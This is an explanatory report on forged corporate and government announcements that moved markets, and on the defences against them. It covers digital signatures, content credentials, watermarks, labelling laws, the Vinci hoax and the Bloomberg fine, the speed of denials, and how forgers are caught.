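The rule lets each service decide how to become certain of a sender's identity. The FCA also considers whether a service sends out 95 percent of announcements within five minutes of receiving them, excluding those that need reformatting. Five minutes is hardly enough time to reach a company's finance director by telephone, so a service has to do most of its identity checks when the company opens its account. Those checks should stop an impostor who signs up as Walmart, but someone who has stolen a real customer's login may still get through. The rules also cover only announcements required by regulation, which might not include a retailer's plan to accept a cryptocurrency.

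Ordinary press-release wires set their own rules. Newswire says an editor reads every release and that it may require extra proof of authorisation for sensitive ones, including those about partnerships and cryptocurrency, both of which were subjects of the false Walmart release.

Notified, the company behind GlobeNewswire, offers customers a badge showing that the identity firm CLEAR has verified the identity of the person who issued a release. This establishes the first of the FCA's three points but not the second, since a verified person may have no authority to speak for Walmart. Having to show an identity document would still deter many forgers, and it might have deterred Mark Jakob.

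### Signing a press release

A digital signature lets readers check a message without trusting the wire that delivered it. The method is easiest to follow with very small numbers. Suppose a company called Acme wants to publish the message "No merger talks".

Acme first reduces the text to a number, called its fingerprint. Here it can number the alphabet from 1 to 26, add up the numbers for the letters in the text, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The sum is 158, so the fingerprint is 26.

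Acme has a secret key, 7, and a public key, the pair of numbers 3 and 33. To sign, it raises the fingerprint to the power of the secret key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

26⁷ mod 33 = 5

It publishes the text with the signature, 5. A reader raises the signature to the power of 3, from the public key:

5³ mod 33 = 125 mod 33 = 26

The reader then calculates the text's fingerprint independently and also gets 26, so the signature is valid. If a forger changes "No" to "New", the letters add up to 171 and the fingerprint becomes 6, which doesn't match 26. The altered text would need the signature 30, and the intended way to calculate that is with the secret key.

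The two keys undo each other because 33 is 3 × 11, and the secret key 7 times the public key 3 is 21, one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). Anybody can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the secret key. A typical real signature of this type, known as RSA, uses a number of at least 617 digits instead of 33, and nobody has a practical way to split it.

Real fingerprints are also much longer. In the example, about one altered text in 33 would have the right fingerprint by chance, compared with about one in 10⁷⁷ for SHA-256, a standard method.

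The mathematics cannot show that the public key belongs to Acme. A forger can make his own pair of keys, publish one as Acme's and sign whatever he likes with the other. Readers therefore rely on a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority signs a statement linking a key to a name. Makers of browsers and other software decide which authorities to trust.

Many certificates confirm only that the applicant controls a particular web address. The Walmart forger controlled his lookalike domain, so he could have obtained a valid certificate for it and used it to sign the release. To detect the forgery, a reader would still have had to notice the extra "corp" in the domain name.

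The signed text also needs a date. Otherwise somebody could circulate a company's old bankruptcy announcement as new, and the signature would still be valid.

A signature helps most when readers know that the issuer always uses one. Suppose 90 percent of the messages that appear to come from an agency are genuine, and forgers can't sign theirs. If the agency signs only 30 percent of its messages, an unsigned one is still 86 percent likely to be genuine, so readers learn almost nothing from a missing signature, even though the agency has done most of the work needed to sign them all. If it signs 99 percent, the figure drops to about 8 percent.

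Few announcements carry a signature that an ordinary investor can check, although companies have begun to sell something similar. In April 2026, FinanceWire began offering a seal called Certidox, which readers scan with a phone app to see where a release came from and whether the issuer has since revoked it (FinanceWire, 2026). Revocation is useful because a correction can reach anyone who scans an old copy.

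But the announcement is an advertisement and does not explain what would stop a forger from pasting a genuine seal onto a false release. An app could expose the forgery by showing the original text beside the seal's details, if the reader compared it with the release. A trading program that acts within seconds would need a seal it could check automatically.

### Content credentials

Pictures and recordings can carry signatures too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, maintains the main standard for these content credentials.

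A C2PA record contains statements about a file, such as which device or program made it, when, and what edits followed. It also contains a fingerprint of the picture or sound, and a signature that covers the whole record and comes with a certificate. To check the file, software recalculates the fingerprint, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. If somebody has altered the picture without updating the record, the new fingerprint won't match the recorded one. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record and keeps the earlier one, so a reader can trace the changes back to the camera.

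The signed record attached to a picture is easy to lose. Many platforms compress pictures on upload and discard the attached data, and a screenshot is a new file that doesn't include the record. A forger can also remove the signature instead of breaking it. Some publishers therefore add an invisible mark to the picture itself, which lets software find a stored copy of the record.

Even an intact record doesn't prove that a scene was real. A camera will sign an unaltered photograph of a fake picture on a screen. In 2025 a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III could combine an unsigned image with a new exposure and sign the result as authentic. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

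Camera makers have nevertheless made good progress. Leica sold the first camera with content credentials in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, attaches them to every picture taken with its camera app. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, began publishing some material with them in 2024. In January 2025 the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia recommended content credentials in joint guidance.

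Social media platforms, where people see most pictures, have done less. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with content credentials to eight social networks, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where it came from. The publication *Indicator* tested several platforms with 516 AI-made posts that year and found that they labelled only about 30 percent.

A missing provenance record means very little unless such records are widely used. The fake picture of the Pentagon would have lacked a camera's signature, but so would nearly all the genuine photographs on Twitter that morning.

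Credentials are more promising for official recordings, because a government can sign everything it publishes. They would also deal with cases that an AI detector gets wrong. If Netanyahu's office had signed his video in Farsi, viewers could have confirmed that it was official even though the voice was artificial.

### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI tool adds to what it generates. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes an image's pixels or a text's choice of words in a way that a matching program can recognise. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a particular tool made the material, but its absence proves little, because the forger may have used a tool without watermarks or removed the pattern.

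Watermarks are not especially hard to remove. *UnMarker* (2025), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, describes an attack that needs no knowledge of how the watermark works. Of the tested watermarks that were designed to survive editing, the best was detectable in only 43 percent of images after the attack. A forger can also try adding a watermark to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss it as AI-made.

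Detectors look for traces that a fake's maker left unintentionally, such as lips that don't quite match the voice. They often do well on the examples used to build them and much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025 by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested them on fakes that had circulated on social media the year before. Freely available detectors scored 50 percent lower on video, 48 percent lower on audio and 45 percent lower on images than they had on older tests. Commercial products did better, but the best one for video was right only about 78 percent of the time.

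Suppose a newsroom uses a detector that is right 78 percent of the time on both real and fake videos, and 50 of the 1,000 videos it checks are fakes. The detector will catch 39 of the fakes but also flag 209 genuine videos, so about five out of six alarms will be false. An editor can use such a result as a reason to call the supposed speaker's office, but it's a poor reason to publish or reject a video.

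Neither tool would have helped with most of the forgeries that moved markets. A person typed the AP tweet, the SEC post and the Emulex release, and nothing in the wording showed that they were forged.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require labels on AI-made material. China's rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels.

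The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set similar duties to begin on 2 August 2026. Makers of AI tools must add machine-readable marks to the tools' output, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving makers of tools already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

California requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio they generate, and a 2025 law moved the start date for this rule to August 2026. The same law gave large platforms until January 2027 to show users the origin data that files carry, and camera makers until 2028 to offer such data on new devices. The platform rule may matter most, because origin data is currently lost on platforms.

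A forger already committing fraud is unlikely to obey a labelling law. Such laws mainly affect him through the companies whose tools he uses, and he can switch to a freely available model and remove its marks. The laws also do not cover text written by a person. FinanceWire's advertisement for its seal cites the European rules, but the false Kroger release would have needed no AI label if a human had written it.

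Labels could even mislead people slightly. Once readers are used to seeing fakes labelled, they may take an unlabelled picture as genuine.

### The Hormuz post

On 10 March 2026, ten days into the war with Iran, the US energy secretary's X account posted that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz". About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait, which Iran had largely closed. Traders could read the claim in an alert from the headline service Newsquawk, *US Energy Secretary Wright says the US Navy has escorted an oil* (2026), stamped 5.14 p.m., apparently London time (1.14 p.m. in Washington).

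Bikales and McLeary (2026) reported in *US official* that crude fell below $80 a barrel and jumped again after the post disappeared. Roytburg (2026) found in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* that one oil fund lost $84 million in market value in ten minutes.

Part of crude's 19 percent fall that day came before the post. Prices "extended declines" after it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026). If crude was trading at around $86.50 just before the post, in line with CME's note, the post accounted for a fall of about 11 percent. That is about twelve times as large as the AP tweet's effect on share prices, although oil prices were very volatile that week anyway.

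Staff deleted the post within minutes. The department told AFP that its employees had "incorrectly captioned" a video, and the White House press secretary confirmed that the Navy had not escorted any vessel (AFP's *White House says US Navy has not escorted tanker* (2026)). AFP says the post appeared on Chris Wright's official account, while Washington Examiner's *Energy secretary says he’ll sign off on future X posts* (2026) says it appeared on the department's. Nobody has reported that either account was hacked.

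A security key would have made no difference, because authorised staff were logged in, and a digital signature on the post would have been valid. The clip was apparently genuine, though the only available description of it is on a games website. Attack of the Fanboy's *Chris Wright falsely claimed the Navy escorted a tanker through Hormuz* says the video showed Wright speaking in Colorado the day before, when he mentioned a tanker passing through the strait but no escort. Content credentials would have confirmed that the footage was real, and a detector would have found no sign of fakery. The false claim was in a sentence typed next to the video, which the video's credentials would not cover.

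Stronger authentication could have made matters worse, because traders sell more when they trust the source. A signed message would have removed their one good reason for doubt, which was that somebody might have hijacked the account.

They had some evidence against the claim. That morning General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the armed forces were only beginning to assess whether escorts were feasible, according to Argus Media. A tracking map could not settle the question because ships were crossing with their transponders off. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the claim a "pure falsehood", but they would probably have denied it even if it were true.

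Either comparing the caption with the video or calling the Pentagon could have revealed the mistake before publication. Two days later, Wright took "full ownership" of the error and promised to review the department's posts personally (Bloomberg Law's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026)). When an interviewer asked whether he would approve each one, he answered, "Yes, I will" (NOTUS's *Chris Wright Says He’ll Personally Review All DOE Communications*).

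Wright would probably have caught this mistake, since he knew what he had said in Colorado. But a cabinet secretary is unlikely to keep reading every routine post for long. A better arrangement would be a short list of subjects, such as military movements and oil reserves, on which nobody may post until the office responsible for the facts has confirmed them.

The mistake also led Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, to accuse American officials of "posting fake news to manipulate markets", according to Attack of the Fanboy. Andy Lipow, an oil analyst, told Roytburg that the market depended on accurate information from the administration and that the quick deletion left people wondering what was happening. Deleting a post does not explain what happened, and copies keep circulating without a correction.

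### What each layer stops

The entries below assume that readers, or their software, actually make the check.

| Layer | Hijacked account | Lookalike | Forged picture or recording | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security key and protected recovery route | Stops most | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Second person's approval | Only if the intruder cannot post without it | No effect | No effect | Stops many, if the second person checks the facts |
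| Identity checks by wires and filing systems | Only if staff confirm the release with the company | Stops most | No effect | No effect |
| Digital signature | Exposes it, unless the intruder also has the secret key | Exposes it, if readers know the issuer's real name and expect a signature | Only if the issuer signs its recordings | No effect, though the issuer can revoke the message afterwards |
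| Content credentials | Only if the owner signs all its pictures with a key the intruder lacks | Same condition | Exposes changes to a signed file, but a forger can remove the record | No effect |
| Watermarks and detectors | No effect on typed text | No effect on typed text | Catch some AI-made fakes, with many false alarms | No effect |
| Labelling law | No effect | No effect | Helps only if the forger's tool adds a mark that survives | No effect |

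## Denials, corrections and the duty to check

When a forgery gets past every other safeguard, someone has to tell the public it is false. A good denial comes quickly, through a channel the forger doesn't control, and from someone in a position to know.

Many denials have been late or ineffective. Emulex's executives were not yet at work, Hawaii's governor did not know his Twitter password, and hackers kept using the Qatari news agency's channels after Qatar's denial. The SEC was better able to respond in 2024, when its chair denied the forgery from his own account, as Blockworks' *SEC's X account fell victim to SIM swap attack* describes. In 2013 the AP could say only that it had not reported any explosions, while the White House could confirm that none had occurred.

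A denial also has to show where it came from, because a forger can write one too.

### The Vinci hoax

At 4.05 p.m. on 22 November 2016, while the Paris stock exchange was open, several news agencies received an emailed press release in the name of the French construction company Vinci. It said that an internal audit had found billions of euros of expenses wrongly moved to the balance sheet, that Vinci had really made a loss in 2015 and early 2016, and that the company had dismissed its finance director.

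The email came from an address at vinci.group, a lookalike of the company's real domain, vinci.com. It linked to a copy of Vinci's website that carried the release in French and English. The executives, auditors and press officer it named were real, but the mobile number listed for the press officer was not his.

Bloomberg's real-time news desk in Paris published its first headline 64 seconds after the email arrived. The two journalists had looked at the date, place and general appearance of the release without reading all 590 words, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 16 septembre 2021* (2021). One told investigators they had thought it was "une énorme nouvelle" (enormous news). Other agencies, including Dow Jones, followed, and Vinci's shares fell 18.28 percent in eight minutes.

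At 4.08 a colleague who used to cover Vinci warned the journalists that Bloomberg had received a fake release about the company in 2014. The colleague also noticed that the web address was wrong. Staff called the number on the release, and the person who answered said it was genuine. But the bureau chief knew Vinci's real head of communications, who denied the story when Bloomberg reached him at 4.10. Bloomberg began deleting its headlines and publishing corrections at 4.14, according to the AMF's *Décision n° 18 du 11 décembre 2019* (2019), a ruling by France's markets regulator. Vinci says that trading in its shares stopped at 4.15 and resumed at 4.19 close to the earlier price. The shares closed down 3.78 percent.

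At 4.27 a second forgery arrived, posing as Vinci's denial. It had almost the same title as a genuine denial that VINCI (2014) had issued after an earlier hoax, and it correctly said that the finance director still had his job. But it did not deny the accounting scandal, and it claimed that the culprits had used information leaked from Vinci's offices. A reader could easily have concluded that the losses were real.

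Vinci says it put its own written denial on its website at 4.49, 22 minutes after the forged denial, and sent the text to the press at 5.02. The regulator gives 5.02 as the time of Vinci's denial. A third false release, at 5.35, contained an anonymous claim of responsibility.

The AMF later advised companies to keep a denial ready to send, maintain a list of emergency contacts and watch for lookalike web addresses. It told news agencies to check the sender's domain and compare releases with those on the authorised distribution services. It also asked Euronext, which runs the Paris exchange, to consider halting trading before a large company's shares moved 10 percent, and to keep it halted long enough for investors to assess the news.

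### Whether a news agency should pay for failing to check

In December 2019 the AMF's enforcement committee fined Bloomberg €5 million. European law forbids people to spread false information that could distort a share price if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. When a journalist does so, the authorities must take press freedom and the profession's codes into account. The committee decided that such a serious announcement, made during trading, called for extra care, and that Bloomberg had published it without checking.

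Bloomberg cut the two journalists' bonuses by €1,500 and €1,000, blaming them for ignoring its procedures, including a program that flagged emails from unknown addresses. But investigators found that the program recognised addresses from only eight of the 40 companies in France's main share index, and Vinci was not one of them. Journalists would have seen the same warning on most genuine releases, and they could dismiss it with one click.

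The Paris appeal court agreed that the journalists should have been suspicious. The release used legal terms that sounded translated from English, described the directors as "very shocked" and denied rumours of insolvency that nobody seems to have heard. Some of this is easier to see in hindsight, because parts of the wording closely resembled a real announcement by the American company WorldCom in 2002. The court cut the fine to €3 million because the committee had given Bloomberg no credit for its quick correction.

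France's highest court upheld the reduced fine in February 2024. Its ruling, translated as *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), protects journalists who follow the profession's codes from punishment for honest mistakes, but allows those who ignore the codes to be punished even if they neither profited nor meant to deceive anyone.

The main argument for liability is that a news agency profits from publishing quickly, but its readers lose money when it makes mistakes. Investors who sold Vinci shares because of the false story lost €6.5 million. A fine gives the agency a reason to consider those losses. American courts provided no such reason when they dismissed the lawsuit over Emulex.

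Press-freedom groups replied that the regulator had punished a victim. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Lettre de soutien apporté à Bloomberg* (2021), which several large news organisations supported, warned that such fines would lead journalists to censor themselves and leave investors less informed. It objected that a financial regulator was deciding how reporters should work, that the fine was far higher than press law would have allowed, and that the AMF had pursued only Bloomberg although other agencies had published the story. Reuters' *France's AMF watchdog fines Bloomberg 5 million over Vinci hoax* quotes a Bloomberg spokesman complaining that the AMF "did not find and punish the perpetrator of the hoax".

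The fear of self-censorship is most convincing when a reporter has a confidential source whose claims the company will deny whether or not they are true, and much weaker when the news is a company's own announcement. Bloomberg needed only about two minutes to establish the truth once alerted, and Vinci's real website would have shown no such release. A duty limited to confirming that an announcement came from the company would therefore delay the news only slightly. But regulators would have to enforce it against every agency, or the careful ones would lose customers to those that published first.

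### How long denials take

The table covers cases with reasonably good times. United Airlines is included although nobody forged the old article about its bankruptcy.

| Case | From false message to first public denial | From denial to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AP tweet, 2013 | A few minutes | Minutes; full recovery within ten minutes of the tweet |
| Vinci, 2016 | 9 minutes (5 by telephone) | About 5 minutes for most of the fall; 3.78% down at the close |
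| Hawaii, 2018 | 13 minutes on social media, 38 by phone alert | No market price involved |
| SEC, 2024 | 15 minutes | Unclear; bitcoin fell by more than it had risen |
| United Airlines, 2008 | 23 minutes | Seventh trading day |
| Avon, 2015 | About 30 minutes | Unknown |
| Qatar, 2017 | 45 minutes | More than three and a half years |
| Walmart and Litecoin, 2021 | Under an hour | Price nearly back to normal at about the same time |
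| Emulex, 2000 | 59 minutes | Incomplete; 6.5% down at the close |
| Pentagon picture, 2023 | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Recovered at least 15 minutes before the denial |

These ten cases cannot show how much the speed of a denial matters. The two fastest denials preceded quick recoveries, but the Pentagon picture had the slowest denial and prices recovered without it. United issued its denial sooner than Emulex did, yet its shares took a week to recover. The cases also differ in how bad the news was, whether outsiders could check it and whether an exchange halted trading. A sharp fall may also cause a quick denial, because it alerts the company that something is wrong.

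The Vinci case is better evidence, because the company's shares began to recover within minutes of Bloomberg's corrections and the appeal court concluded that the corrections had helped. However, trading stopped at almost the same time, so the halt may also have contributed to the recovery.

A faster denial also helps people who would otherwise sell before it arrives, even if the price recovers quickly. If investors' losses on Vinci built up evenly over the eight minutes between Bloomberg's first headline and its first correction, they lost about €800,000 a minute. Publishing the spokesman's denial at 4.10 instead of 4.14 would then have saved them roughly €3 million.

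### Beliefs that outlast a correction

A false claim can keep influencing people after they learn it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues studied it in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, using made-up posts about fictional politicians.

*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports an experiment that is closer to the stock market. In it, 1,500 people estimated what percentage of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. They saw one analyst's opinion, either alone or with a short story that supported it, and then learned whether the opinion was about this company or a different one. If it was about a different company, they should have ignored it.

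An irrelevant opinion moved participants' estimates by about 1 percentage point on its own and by 4.2 points when it came with a story. About a third of this extra effect came from people who said the story had not influenced them, and the effect disappeared when the researchers made the story neutral in tone. Participants were also more confident after a false story, although their estimates were further from the correct answer.

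This could help explain why United's shares stayed low after everyone knew the article was old, and why Vinci's did not recover completely. Both reports were vivid stories of a company in trouble. But the experiment measured small changes in belief among people recruited online, who weren't trading. In a real market, other traders could profit by correcting such mistakes.

In *To Correct or Not to Correct*, Du, Wang and Lin (2025) gave students a misleading article that promoted an investment. The students accepted a correction more readily when it came after a delay and when the article had disclosed that its author was paid. This result complicates the advice to correct false news as fast as possible, but the students had time to think and no falling price to worry about. For a forgery like the one about Vinci, it makes more sense to deny the story at once and repeat the correction later.

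### The liar's dividend

Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. A liar can then dismiss a genuine recording as fake. For example, a commander on trial might claim that somebody had cloned his voice in a video of him giving an unlawful order. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that such a claim can help him in the proceedings even if the judges reject it.

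In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno describe five survey experiments that tested the idea with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. Among people who had read about the scandal, the response reduced opposition to the politician from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. It made no significant difference among those who had seen a video of the scandal.

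Video may not offer the same protection now. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that politicians may succeed in discrediting genuine recordings too. That is plausible because people have since seen many more convincing fakes, but one new experiment doesn't establish how much has changed. All these studies also concern voters judging a politician, and those voters have less at stake than an official judging a threat from another country.

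*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that digital signatures would make some recordings harder to deny and others easier. Suppose 90 of every 100 damaging recordings are genuine and none is signed. A politician who calls one of them fake has a 10 percent chance of being right. If cameras then sign 80 of the genuine ones, nobody can plausibly deny those, but a politician who calls one of the 20 unsigned recordings fake has a 50 percent chance of being right. A whistleblower who leaves out the signature to avoid being identified would find it harder to convince people.

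Honest victims of a forgery also suffer, as Qatar did, because their denials sound like a liar's. People can doubt even proof. In March 2026 Netanyahu posted a "proof of life" video, and the encyclopedia entry *Liar's dividend* cites a *New York Times* report that AI was making people unsure what was real.

### Catching forgers

A forger's trades can expose him, because very few people will have made a large bet at the right time. Mark Jakob had sold Emulex shares short the week before his hoax. The SEC froze two accounts linked to the Avon bid within three weeks, and Chinese regulators matched Sun Zheyuan's articles to his futures trades. Christopher Woolcott gave himself away before he could profit by using a single handset, and Jonathan Moylan, who was not trying to profit, did so by using his own phone number.

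Financial penalties alone would have done little to deter Jakob. He gained about $241,000 and avoided a loss of about $97,000, so the hoax was worth about $338,000 to him. When he was caught, he had to give up $353,000 and pay a penalty of about $103,000, which left him $118,000 worse off than if he had done nothing. On those figures, a forger who cared only about money would go ahead unless he thought his chance of being caught was at least 74 percent. Most of the deterrence therefore had to come from prison and the $100 million restitution order.

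Forgers who work across borders or trade cryptocurrency, like the unidentified people behind the Litecoin and Bitcoin Cash hoaxes, are probably much less likely to be caught. A 2020 report for the AMF, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, found that online market criminals faced fairly low risks because regulators' powers differed between countries and evidence was slow to cross borders.

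A forger who wants attention or disruption doesn't need to trade, so investigators have no suspicious trade to trace and courts have no profit to confiscate. State-backed forgers are even harder to deter because their own government is unlikely to hand them over. Another government could retaliate with sanctions, but it would first need to be confident about who was responsible. Nobody has publicly proved who hacked Qatar's news agency, for example.

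It is still unclear what kind of forger targeted Vinci. The AMF investigated trading in the company's shares, and French prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry but closed it without identifying anyone. The third false release claimed responsibility for the hoax, but Vinci called it a "pseudo-claim".
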